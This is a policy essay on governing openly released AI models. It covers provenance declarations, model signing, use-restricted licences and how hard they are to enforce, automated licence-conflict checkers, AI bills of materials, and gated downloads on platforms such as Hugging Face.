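An uploader who wants to hide a model's parent can leave out the statement, claim to have trained the model from scratch, or name a different parent. One motive is that an openly declared derivative of a restricted or withdrawn model is easy to find and remove. The platform can't treat a missing statement as suspicious, because missing statements are common. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named a base model, and 7.1% named their training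 datasets. Some of the rest have no parent, and many uploaders probably never filled in the field.

A platform could require every uploader either to name a parent model or to declare that there is none. Someone hiding a parent would then have to lie, which would give the platform clear grounds to remove the model if it discovered the lie. To do that, the platform needs evidence that doesn't depend on the uploader. Matching the hashes of unchanged layers, as Sentry allows, would catch some lightly modified models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) covers tests of a model's origin.

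### Refusing unsigned models

The best argument for refusing unsigned uploads is one Kalu and Davis (2025) make in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*: a signature can follow a file onto mirrors, company servers or machines without an internet connection, while a platform's own security controls don't. Some large developers already sign voluntarily. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, signs all of its Command models on Hugging Face, according to its *Securing AI supply chains* (2025).

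The closest thing to a trial of refusing unsigned releases comes from pnpm, a program that installs npm packages. In November 2025 it added an optional setting that refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro tried to install 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones with the setting on. It blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the others. One security fix caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. A maintainer had published it by hand in 2023, without the attestation that newer versions carried, so pnpm treated it as a possible takeover.

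The setting also missed most attacks. It compares a release's evidence with that of earlier releases, and only 17.5% of the attacked packages in GitHub's database had any earlier evidence. The setting flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed in detail, and the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding evidence of their own. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41, because maintainers and registries usually removed them within hours.

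Banning all unsigned models would be far more disruptive than pnpm's setting, which doesn't affect packages that never had evidence. Applied to Hugging Face's existing catalogue, a ban would remove almost everything, including useful models whose uploaders have moved on and won't sign them. The platform would have to exempt old models and sign new ones automatically at upload, as Kaggle's prototype does. Automatic signing is worth doing because it would require almost no work from uploaders and would help users detect later tampering.

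A signing requirement shouldn't raise expectations about the models themselves, though. Solarin and colleagues found that packages with attestations were much easier to verify, but mostly because the projects that adopt attestations also build their software more carefully. On the same set of packages, the attestations themselves raised the share verified by at most 3.6 percentage points. Requiring attestations from other projects wouldn't make those projects build their software more carefully.

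Refusing unsigned models is a poor way to limit misuse. Kilcher could have met the strictest identity requirement and published GPT-4chan unchanged. Passport checks might deter some makers of sexual deepfakes, but applying them to every uploader would expose many people who have done nothing wrong. A platform that wants that deterrent should require proof of identity only for uploads that pose a specific danger, such as image models tuned on a real person's face.

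## Licences that restrict use

A licence is an owner's permission for others to use something, and the owner can attach conditions. Software developers have attached them for decades, sometimes on moral grounds. Gorwa and Veale cite one licence under which the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil".

Suppose a model's licence forbids harassment, and someone publishes a version tuned to harass people. In theory that person has lost the right to use the model. The developer can demand that they stop, and the platform can cite the licence breach as a reason to remove the version instead of relying on its own opinion of it.

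### Permissive and use-restricted licences

Most popular models come with no such condition. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences, which allow almost any use if people keep the notices. Apache-2.0 alone covered 223 of them. It grants broad rights without requiring anyone to accept terms, and its conditions for passing a model on don't restrict how people use it.

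Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, makes up 19.2% of the 500, mostly under Apache-2.0. Alibaba publishes a usage policy that forbids harmful uses, but doesn't mention it in Qwen's model cards or licences. Someone who tunes an Apache-licensed Qwen model to write racist abuse and publishes the result therefore doesn't break the licence, though Hugging Face could still remove the model under its own rules.

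Use-restricted licences are meant to fill this gap. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) made the original case for them. The best-known family is the Responsible AI License, or RAIL. An OpenRAIL licence lets anyone use, change and share a model, subject to a list of forbidden uses. BLOOM, a large language model from the BigScience research collaboration, and the image generator Stable Diffusion both came out under such licences in 2022. Between September 2022 and January 2023, OpenRAIL's share of Hugging Face's model repositories rose from 0.54% to 9.81%, according to figures that Gorwa and Veale cite.

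McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, counted more broadly, including licences that companies such as Meta write for their own models. Of the nearly 650,000 Hugging Face models with a licence, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence.

The forbidden uses range from specific to very vague. These examples come from McDuff and colleagues, Gorwa and Veale, and Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*:

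| Model or licence | A forbidden use |
|---|---|
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" |
| Llama 2 and 3 (Meta) | To "facilitate the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying of individuals" |
| Gemma (Google) | "Generating content that promotes or encourages hatred" |
| Stable Diffusion | To provide "medical advice and medical results interpretation" |
| Falcon 180B (Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi) | To exploit or harm "minors and/or living beings in any way" |
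| Baichuan 2 (China) | Breaking Chinese law |

Read literally, Falcon's clause would stop a farmer from using the model to plan pest control.

McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could build their own licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. In 14 months, people made just over 300 licences. They most often chose clauses against deception, lawbreaking and malware, and least often those about death or injury, perhaps because it is harder to imagine a text generator causing either.

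### Passing the restrictions on

A use restriction would achieve little if it applied only to people who downloaded the original model. A hobbyist could then fine-tune Stable Diffusion and publish the new version under the MIT licence, and anyone who downloaded that version would not be bound by the restriction.

RAIL licences therefore also cover derivatives. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that BLOOM's licence restricts uses of "the large language model and its derivatives". Anyone who publishes a derivative has to keep the restrictions in their own terms, so the ban on harassment would apply to the hobbyist's version and to a compressed copy that a repackager made from it. Developers of traditional open-source software use a similar device, copyleft, to keep later versions of a program free.

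Since Llama 3.1, Meta's licence has required the name of any derivative to begin with "Llama", which helps enforcement by making derivatives easy to find when their developers comply.

The chain depends on every uploader copying the terms correctly, and many drop or change them.

### How a developer would enforce a restriction

Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion 2, forbids using the model to harass others. Someone who tunes it on photographs of a classmate and uploads the result to make fake nudes of her would break that rule.

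A developer can enforce a use restriction only after someone notices a violation. Stability AI can't see what people do with downloaded weights, and McDuff and colleagues found that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find a restricted model inside someone's software but can't detect whether the software's owner is using the model to harass anyone. In practice the developer relies on reports from the public.

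Next, someone with standing has to complain. The licence is an agreement between Stability AI and the people who use its model, so the classmate generally couldn't sue under it. She could report the model to the platform, and she might have claims under privacy or deepfake laws. Public authorities can also act without relying on the licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney used California's unfair-competition law to sue the owners of websites that made nonconsensual intimate imagery with altered open models.

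If Stability AI sued, it would have to prove that the uploaded model was derived from its own, that the licence bound the uploader, and that the licence forbade the use. It would also need the uploader's name, which the platform may not have. When Gorwa and Veale wrote, model platforms didn't verify users' contact details.

A copyright notice to the platform is much cheaper than a lawsuit. Platforms generally have to take down infringing material promptly once they know about it, or risk liability. Under the US procedure, the uploader can contest the removal but has to give a name. This may discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous as well as those with something to hide.

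Notices work best when the platform can see the infringement on the page, as with a pirated film. But a breach of a use restriction usually happens on someone else's computer, so the platform may have to judge whether a model is for harassment, or whether its images are "realistic", with little evidence beyond the model's page.

Hugging Face's August 2023 content policy banned anything that violates "an applicable License", so its staff could remove a model for breaking a licence without a court ruling or a formal copyright notice.

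### The Xi Jinping singing models

Hugging Face used a licence this way in August 2023, in a dispute that Gorwa and Veale describe under the heading "Xi Jinping Won't Sing". A user had uploaded a model called XiJinPing_Singing, which apparently let people generate audio of the Chinese leader singing whatever they liked. The user also uploaded one named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a nickname critics use to mock Xi.

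Hugging Face removed both. It published a partly redacted takedown request for the first and none for the second, so outsiders can't tell whether the complaint came from the Chinese government, the author of the underlying software or someone else.

Its staff justified the removal by citing the licence of SoftVC VITS, the voice-conversion project behind the singing model. Section 4 of that licence forbids using the project for illegal, religious or political activities. Satire about a head of state is political, so their reading of the clause was fair. But many countries protect this kind of satire, and the staff removed it worldwide because one software project's licence forbids political use.

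GitHub had faced similar requests in 2021, when a Beijing industry association asked it to remove programs that imitated Xi's voice. The association relied on Chinese law, not a licence. GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide, and Gorwa and Veale could still open many of the repositories from Europe.

The licence gave Hugging Face a neutral-sounding reason for a decision that was hard to defend on its merits. This could easily happen again, because the platform lets uploaders use any licence, including one they wrote themselves. Gorwa and Veale conclude that when a platform has to enforce such licences itself, they become "more expensive, less consistent, and more narrowly applicable forms of content moderation".

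A platform could avoid much of the trouble with use restrictions by enforcing only a short, published list of standard ones. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) argues for standard clauses and finds that existing licences already overlap a good deal. The list would include a ban on harassment but should leave out a ban on all political activity.

### Whether the restrictions are binding

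Henderson and Lemley doubt that most of these restrictions would survive in an American court, mainly because developers probably don't own a copyright in model weights. US copyright protects work in which a person exercised creative control. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably one, since they specify how a computer turns an input into an output.

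No court has settled whether copyright covers model weights. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a guide for researchers, says many organisations are taking a "calculated risk" that it does. In *For Approval*, an August 2026 discussion of a proposed model licence on an Open Source Initiative mailing list, one participant described a belief that weights are a derivative of the training data because they hold it in compressed form. That theory would mostly help the people who created the training data, and AI companies are fighting it in court.

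Copyright matters here because it binds everyone, including people who never saw the licence. Even if model weights did qualify for copyright, a copyright claim might not cover every use the licence forbids. Courts distinguish conditions closely tied to copying from other promises, which the owner can enforce only as a contract. A promise not to harass people may well be enforceable only as a contract.

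A contract binds only those who agreed to it. A user who clicks to accept Meta's terms before downloading Llama has probably made a contract with Meta, but someone who downloads the same weights from another account's copy, with no terms on the page, probably hasn't. Even if Meta sued the first user, it would struggle to put a figure on its own losses when the harm fell on somebody else.

Contract claims face another obstacle in the United States, where federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses are less likely to be overridden than bans on building rival models, because they protect interests such as privacy and safety.

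Computer-crime law is unlikely to help against models whose safeguards have been removed. Some scholars have suggested that removing them could count as unauthorised access, but Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch because the developer has already handed over the whole model.

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms by 2025, despite clear evidence of misuse. Companies that keep a model on their own servers can suspend accounts, as OpenAI did to the developer of a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Developers who release their weights can't cut anyone off in this way. By Henderson and Lemley's account, these developers came closest to legal enforcement in 2023, when Meta sent copyright notices to get unofficial copies of the first Llama model taken down. The notices concerned who could distribute the model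 rather than how people used it. Meta gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

Cost can't fully explain the lack of lawsuits, because the companies that could sue are some of the world's richest. They may worry that losing would weaken their licences, or that winning would set a precedent others could use against them. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, so they don't want courts to enforce online terms too strictly.

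### Whether they deter anyone

A licence restriction can change behaviour without a lawsuit. Large companies employ people to read licences, and SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* tells staff to consult the company's open-source office when they develop AI services. A company like that will probably avoid a forbidden use, or choose another model, even if its lawyers doubt that the clause is enforceable.

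*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* favours licences that restrict use, but acknowledges that an independent developer may be unable to enforce one against a large corporation.

People who set out to do harm are the least likely to care about licence terms, because someone willing to risk prosecution won't worry much about breaching a contract with a developer such as Stability AI. Almost all licences for open image models prohibit making nonconsensual intimate imagery, and people have used those models to make it anyway.

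Developers don't always appear to take their own terms seriously. Henderson and Lemley found that models freely answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice, even though their developers' policies restricted such use.

All this suggests that the restrictions mostly affect people who were unlikely to cause serious harm. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody can count the abuses the restrictions may have prevented. Chae and colleagues list the effect on misuse as a question for future research.

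### The open-source objection

Supporters of open-source software object to use restrictions on principle because they believe users should be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute changed versions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't approve licences that discriminate against a "field of endeavour", such as weapons research or medicine. Supporters also worry that a developer who bans harmful uses could later ban competitors or critics, and the Xi Jinping case makes this worry plausible.

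The objection is also practical. The GPL, a common copyleft licence, forbids anyone to add restrictions when they pass the code on, so developers can't combine GPL code with RAIL terms.

Defenders of use restrictions reply that models differ from ordinary programs because they can do far more than their developers planned, and developers can't recall them after release. Without a licence that allows some control, a cautious developer might not release the weights. Developers can also put the code under an open-source licence and restrict only the model. The French government's centre for digital regulation prefers a similar compromise, a very open model whose licence "does not allow unethical usage".

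Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. Their position is more convincing than either side's. A law against sexual deepfakes applies to everyone, whatever licence the model came with, and gives prosecutors or victims a claim that doesn't depend on Stability AI's willingness to sue. Licences are more useful where legislation is slow or absent, but in those cases they also depend most on a private company's judgment.

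### A proposal to combine model cards, policies and licences

Chae and colleagues proposed in 2026 that developers make three documents work together: a model card to inform users, an acceptable-use policy to set limits, and a licence to give those limits legal force. At present the documents often contradict each other, as Qwen's permissive licence and separate policy do. The researchers' survey also found no meaningful link between a model's downloads and how thoroughly its card covered risks.

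Their expanded model card would cover a model's origins, including any other model that generated its training data or judged its answers. Developers would also report how they trained the model to refuse harmful requests, how it responded to specific attempts to get round those refusals, and what they hadn't tested. They also propose standard templates for the use policy, with Meta's policy for Llama 4 as a working example.

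The legal part is a rewritten Apache-2.0 with the use policy attached. A developer could end the licence of anyone who seriously broke the policy, who would then have to stop using and distributing the model. Anyone who passed the model on would have to include the licence, and anyone who changed the model would have to record the change in the model card. The licence also covers "intellectual property or other rights" instead of copyright alone. This is a sensible precaution if weights turn out to have no copyright, though a licence can't give the developer rights they don't already have.

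Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits would be difficult. They would rely partly on platforms to show terms before a download, take reports from users, give well-documented models more prominence, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Critics might say the extra paperwork would discourage small developers. Chae and colleagues answer that people who build on models are more expert than ordinary consumers and will make better use of the information, and that voluntary standards may head off stricter laws.

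The proposal would help most with new models from developers who already want to set limits, because it would stop them from releasing models under a permissive licence that conflicts with their own policies. It can't do much about models already in circulation. Alibaba could release the next Qwen under the new terms, but Apache-2.0 grants its rights irrevocably, so anyone could keep using and modifying the versions already released under that licence.

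## Automated licence checks

A use restriction reaches later users only if each uploader passes it on, and many don't. An automated licence checker looks for missing documents and for terms that conflict with those of the parent model or training data.

A hobbyist might fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and upload the result with Apache-2.0 as its licence label. Meta's licence restricts how people use the model and Apache-2.0 doesn't, so the label offers rights that the hobbyist cannot grant. *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), a scan of about 2.9 million models by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that such models exist. A simple count of labels records them as Apache-licensed.

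### Reading the label and the licence files

An automated check starts with the licence label because it is already machine-readable. Nearly 70% of the models in RedMonk's scan had no label, but popular models are labelled more often. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found a licence for 73% of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and Chae and colleagues found one for 85% of the top 500. A platform that made labels compulsory would have to ask the uploaders of about two million existing models to add them, and hardly anyone uses most of those models.

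Next, the checker looks for the licence. ScanCode, a free scanner, lists the files in a project, unpacks any archives and extracts the text. It then compares the text with an index of known licences and detection rules. The library behind the index has more than 2,300 licence texts, according to AboutCode's *ScanCode LicenseDB*. ScanCode finds copyright notices by using a grammar of their usual forms, such as "Copyright 2024" followed by a name. It gives the line numbers of each match so that a person can check the original.

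A licence scanner may report a match when a file only mentions a licence. In a sample result in ScanCode's *Basic Options*, the line "License: Apache-2.0" scores 100% because it exactly matches a detection rule, though it contains none of the licence's terms. A check that requires the full text needs a separate threshold for how much of it must be present.

Automated checks can mistake a modified licence for the standard one. Some Kimi and Mistral models have a "Modified MIT License", which RedMonk considers neither MIT nor open source. Such a file can contain the whole MIT text plus one new condition, so a high match score may hide that condition. ScanCode's developers list "extra-words" among the detection errors they look for. *Open Source, Hidden Costs*, a 2025 review of research on licence tools, reports that customised licences make it harder to identify a licence and assess its risks.

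### Tracing parents and comparing terms

To find conflicts, the checker traces what the upload was built from. It reads the metadata fields for the base model and training datasets, looks up those repositories, and repeats the process for their parents. Most uploaders leave both fields empty, so the search often ends at the first step. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explores a way to fill in missing metadata by comparing models' "fingerprints".

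The last step is to compare the licences. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) built a rule engine for this, called LicenseRec, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. It treats a licence as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions, and two licences conflict when one requires something the other prohibits. For example, a model's licence might require people to share source code when they distribute their work, while the application's licence forbids sharing it.

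The researchers stored the answers in a table of licence pairs. They started with an existing table for ordinary software licences, added Creative Commons' published rules, and worked through the AI licences by hand. They found that many AI licences require their terms to accompany the model into any application, even if the application's own code has a different licence.

For the hobbyist's upload, the engine would look up Llama 3.2's licence as the parent and Apache-2.0 as the child, report a conflict, and suggest alternatives. If a model has several parents, the engine finds the licences compatible with all of them and ranks these by how often developers use them. Sometimes no such licence exists. If a model was trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use, giving the model a new licence can't make it suitable for a commercial product.

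### Conflicts between models and applications

Jewitt and colleagues used the engine to audit 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and about 140,000 projects on GitHub. To link models to applications, they searched GitHub for Python files that named any of 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They parsed the code to confirm that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They used ScanCode to identify the projects' licences.

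Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the engine's rules. Nearly all of these applications had a permissive licence that dropped a restriction in the model's licence. In 84.9% of the conflicts, an application with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific licence, such as OpenRAIL or Llama. When a model had an AI-specific licence, the application kept a licence of that kind in only 0.4% of cases.

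The 35.5% figure depends heavily on which compatibility rules are used. Of the same links, 3.2% had conflicts under the European Commission's compatibility table and 1.1% under a table from an earlier research project. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the gap to the older tables' poor coverage of AI licences.

Other studies, using stricter rules and different samples, have found higher rates. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found at least one conflict in 52% of 68,778 supply chains. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports compliance risks in 55.46% of more than 900,000 models. *The New Frontier of AI Licensing* (2026), which introduces a checker called LISCAN.AI, reports incompatibilities in 89.7% of derivative models. Some of the problems these tools flag are trivial. Wang and colleagues count an MIT-licensed program that uses an Apache-2.0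 model as a conflict, though developers routinely combine the two. That pair makes up 15% of the conflicts they found between software and models.

The audit suggests that someone who installs an application will rarely find the model's restrictions among the application's own licences. Even the 35.5% figure doesn't measure the share of applications that break the law, because many of these applications probably don't contain the model. Instead, a line of code downloads it from Hugging Face when the program runs, and an MIT licence on the program needn't cover the model.

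LicenseRec could suggest at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the application conflicts. A developer would still have to adopt that licence, and might need permission from everyone who had contributed code. Resolving the remaining conflicts would require a different model.

### What a strict gate would reject

The same group's 2026 audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked at the more basic problem of repositories that lack licence texts and notices. Licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 require people who pass a work on to include the licence text and preserve notices, which they can't do if the original repository has neither.

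The researchers traced 124,278 supply chains, each running from a dataset through a model to a GitHub application. They took the chains in which all three had permissive licence labels and scanned the repositories with ScanCode. They counted a repository as having the licence text if it contained at least 90% of that text.

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
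| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

If Hugging Face required permissively labelled models to include both the licence text and a copyright notice, 132 of these 4,077 models would pass. Requiring the licence text alone would raise that number to only 171.

A check that required both the full licence text and a copyright notice would reject some of the most useful models on the platform. At least 907 applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that programs can compare their meaning. Its repository has an Apache-2.0 label but not the full licence text. Google's bert-base-uncased includes the text but names no copyright holder. Only 7 of 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organisations had both documents, and none of the seven came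 from Google, Meta, OpenAI or Nvidia.

These gaps are a nuisance for a company's lawyers, but they don't indicate that a model is dangerous. Most aren't even breaches by the uploader, because the conditions bind people who redistribute somebody else's work, not authors who leave the text out of their own repositories.

The sample isn't typical of the whole platform because it covers only models with declared training data and at least one GitHub application that uses them. The researchers don't know whether this makes the results look better or worse. Their file search could also miss a licence in an unusual place, but in a check against full scans it missed every licence in only 2.2% of model repositories, far too few to explain the result.

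The gap between the two platforms probably has more to do with design than with care. GitHub shows visitors a list of files, and programmers expect to see one called LICENSE. Hugging Face has a metadata field for the licence instead. In 2024, its *Licenses* page asked uploaders to add the licence text as a file only if they chose the label "other".

Licensing documents often get lost further down the supply chain, even when the original has them. Of 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an application, only 5.75% preserved the model's copyright notice.

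### Blocking, warning and repair

A platform can refuse an upload that fails a licence check, publish it with a warning, or try to fix the problem itself. Refusal gets the most attention from uploaders, and PyPI already does it in a limited way. Python's *PEP 639*, a recent standard for licence information, lets developers name a licence in a fixed format and list the files that contain it. According to *PEP 639, Round 3*, a discussion of the proposal, PyPI must reject invalid entries. Projects that don't use the new fields face no extra restrictions.

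This check is narrow but can still disrupt a legitimate project. In *Expressing project vs. distribution licenses post-PEP 639*, a maintainer of pyarrow, a data-processing package, describes how PyPI refused an upload at the end of a complicated release because the package's metadata listed a LICENSE.txt file that wasn't in the package. The maintainer understood the purpose of the check but found the timing "a bit frustrating". PyPI was right about the missing file, but a platform that blocks uploads because of supposed licence conflicts will sometimes be wrong.

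Tests of the licence checker LISCAN.AI give an idea of how often such tools raise false alarms. Its developers worked out the compatibility rules with senior attorneys and tested the checker on 188 licence combinations, 88 of which contained real conflicts. Depending on the language model it used, between 85.4% and 92.9% of the conflicts it flagged were real, compared with 65.7% for an older tool. If a platform with LISCAN.AI's accuracy received 3,000 uploads a day and flagged 1,000 of them, it would wrongly accuse roughly 70 to 150 developers every day.

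Developers whose uploads are blocked would need a way to appeal, and someone qualified to answer. Wang and colleagues read 171 licence discussions on Hugging Face model pages and found that half were still unresolved after two years, while 61% of licence discussions on GitHub closed within a day. A blocked developer might reasonably pick whichever label gets the file through rather than wait, leaving the platform with more labels but less accurate ones.

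If a check is wrong, a warning does less harm than failing the project outright, and a warning can also be graded. AboutCode's *License Clarity Scoring in ScanCode* describes how the ScanCode scanner scores licence clarity from 0 to 100. A project gets 40 points for declaring a licence where people expect to find it and 40 if the licence is recognisable. Including the full licence text adds 10 points, and a copyright notice adds another 10. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would score at least 80, which describes its licence information much more fairly than "fail". The scanner deducts 20 points if a project declares a permissive licence but contains material under conflicting terms.

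Some developers respond to warnings. Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to active, widely used projects. Developers confirmed 11, rejected 9 and hadn't answered the other 40 when the paper came out. *The New Frontier of AI Licensing* reports a better response on Hugging Face, where developers answered 31 of 56 reports and confirmed 29. They updated the licence documents in 14 cases, changed the licence to match the base model's in 11, and added a missing licence in 4. These were individual reports from researchers, and people would probably pay less attention to an automatic banner on hundreds of thousands of pages.

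Platforms could repair the most common licensing fault automatically. When an uploader chooses Apache-2.0, the platform could add the standard licence text to the repository and ask for the copyright holder's name. This would take a few seconds and fix most of the failures in the 2026 audit.

Automated repair can't establish whether a licence label was correct in the first place. In July 2026 the developer of demucs, a program that separates a song into its instruments, published its weights on Hugging Face with an MIT label. omer3211, who maintains a paid tool that uses the model, asked on its page whether the label was intentional. In earlier discussions the developer had written that the MIT licence didn't cover the weights and that they were for research. He may have changed his mind, but only he can confirm that. If the platform automatically added the full MIT text, it could make a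 mistaken label look deliberate.

Platforms should add missing standard licence texts, warn about possible conflicts, and block only contradictions that the uploader can see and correct at once, as PyPI does.

### Inventories of AI components

Every platform and company that wants to check a model currently has to piece together its history from scratch. An AI bill of materials is meant to save them this work. It is a machine-readable inventory that lists a model's licence, base model, training data and known limits in a standard format. Programmers already use similar inventories to track the packages in ordinary software.

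SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for AI bills of materials, which are inventories of an AI system's components. SPDX added sections for models and datasets in April 2024. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the model section can record safety considerations and evidence of compliance as well as provenance. Few tools can fill in these inventories automatically. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) presents one that uses a language model to help collect the information from software developers use to manage their training runs.

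An inventory can include only information that someone has recorded. Erfan and colleagues generated one for each of their 97,940 models, using a tool from the software-security organisation OWASP that scores completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. Only 39% of the inventories named a dataset, 17% described technical limitations, and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had the description field filled in, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

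The tool probably caused some of the blanks. It found no statement of intended use for any of the models, although Google's card for bert-base-uncased, for example, has a section on it. Many of the 269 inventories with the top score belonged to repackaged copies, so a high score is not evidence that a model came from its original developer.

### Safety-stripped models and use restrictions

Passing a licence check is weak evidence that a model is safe, because no step in the check involves running the model. Someone could remove the safety training from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and upload the result with Meta's licence, the required notices, a name that begins with "Llama" and a link to the original. That upload would pass every step, while the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would fail because a text file is missing. A Qwen model with its safety training removed would pass even more easily,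 because most Qwen licences have no use restrictions to preserve.

If someone removed the safety training from a Llama model and labelled it as MIT-licensed, an automated licence checker would report a conflict. The uploader could then correct the label, and the modified model would stay online.

Correcting the MIT label would still do some good, because it would put Meta's ban on harassment back on the page, where anyone building on the model could see it. Even if no court would enforce the ban, the platform could cite it when removing a derivative made for harassment. If the MIT label stayed, the maker of that derivative could plausibly claim not to have known about the ban.

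Licence checks can help most against misuse when someone uploads a model derived from one with a use-restricted licence. When the uploader names the base model, the platform could fill in the same licence on the upload form and ask for a reason if the uploader changes it. The platform wouldn't need to interpret any legal text. The most common conflict LISCAN.AI found, with 14,873 cases, was an Apache-2.0 label on a derivative of Llama 3. A pre-filled form would prevent most new cases like these if the uploader names the base model.

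The form would mainly help people who don't know the rules, since anyone hiding a model's origin could leave the field blank. Some developers contacted by LISCAN.AI's creators, for example, hadn't realised that Llama 3.3's licence set any requirements for a derivative's name.

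## Gated downloads and other access friction

A licence binds people more firmly if they have agreed to it, and a gate can require them to agree before downloading. Meta gates its Llama models on Hugging Face this way.

Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains how to restrict access to a model's weights. New repositories are open by default. To gate a model, the owner enables access requests on its settings page. Anyone can still visit the model's page, but only approved users can download the weights.

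Someone who wants the model has to log in and request access in a browser, by clicking a button that shares their username and email address with the owner. The owner can also add terms to accept and a form with text boxes, tick boxes, dates and a list of countries. The platform's sample form asks for a company, a country and a purpose, which can be "Research", "Education" or "Other".

By default, the platform approves every request immediately. Owners who want to choose their users have to switch to manual approval and accept or reject each person, though they can automate this with a program. When Meta first released Llama 2, for example, people had to apply on Meta's own website. Another developer, TrelisResearch, uses the approval system to sell access.

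Approved users can download the files in their browser. To download them with a script, users need an access token, a password-like string that they create in their account settings. Owners can withdraw approval at any time without notice, which prevents further downloads.

Hugging Face says a common use of gating is to give early access to research models. The default settings suit that purpose much better than keeping out people who mean harm, because anyone with an email address can get in.

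### From a warning to a verified institution

A platform or owner can make access harder in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Form of friction | What the user has to do | Easiest way past it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Read a notice | Dismiss it |
| Click-through | Log in, share an email address and accept terms | Use a throwaway address |
| Form | Give an employer, country or purpose | Make up the answers |
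| Age or country check | Enter a birth date or connect from an allowed country | Enter a false date or hide the connection's location |
| Human approval | Wait for the owner's decision | Pose as a plausible applicant |
| Verified institution | Prove a job or qualification | Use an insider or a stolen account |

At every level, people can also get the weights from somebody who already has them.

Hugging Face's date field could ask for a date of birth, but the user can type any date. A real age check needs an identity document or an age estimate from a photograph of the user's face. It might stop some teenagers from downloading a model to make nude images of classmates. It wouldn't stop adults from making such images, and every adult user would have to go through the check too. That burden is hard to justify except for models made to produce sexual images.

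Country checks are easier to run. Hugging Face lets owners of gated models block users in the European Union, for models whose licences forbid distribution there. It works out each user's location from their IP address, so users can get round the block with a virtual private network, which hides their real location.

A passport check would deter more people, but it would be less useful to investigators than it might seem. Suppose 10,000 people verified their identity to download an image model, and one of them used it offline to make a fake nude. The police could get 10,000 names from the download records, but they couldn't tell from those records who made the image.

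Requiring proof of a qualification restricts access much further. Hugging Face's *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, a demonstration page, tells applicants that they need a certificate in research ethics. The standard form has no field for uploading documents, so the owner would have to check each certificate outside the form. This might be manageable for a specialised biology model with a few hundred users, but not for Llama. The requirement would also exclude capable people who work outside universities and companies.

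Cloud services can restrict what people do with a model after they get access. In Amazon's model catalogue, JumpStart, users who accept a gated model's licence can run and fine-tune it. AWS's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models* shows how a customer's administrator can block the fine-tuning. This works because the training happens on Amazon's machines. Hugging Face cannot stop someone from fine-tuning a downloaded model on their own computer.

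*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators match the level of friction to the model. Small teaching models would be open to anonymous users. More capable research models would require registration, and the strongest of these might also require identity checks and a gated download. The most capable models would stay on servers that only vetted organisations could use. A model's tier would depend on its highest rating across four factors: capability, autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its purpose and safety record. A model specialised in biological design could therefore face tighter controls than an equally capable general model.

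The proposal is weakest on gated downloads. Toh and Jain list monitoring and revocation among the controls that gating preserves, but they also explain that a developer can do neither once someone has downloaded a copy. The owner then has only a list of names and the power to refuse future requests.

### How common gating is

In Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, gated models accounted for 3.6% of downloads in 2025, up from practically none in 2022 and earlier. Models that only asked users to accept conditions made up 2.4% of downloads, and those that also asked for information made up 1.2%.

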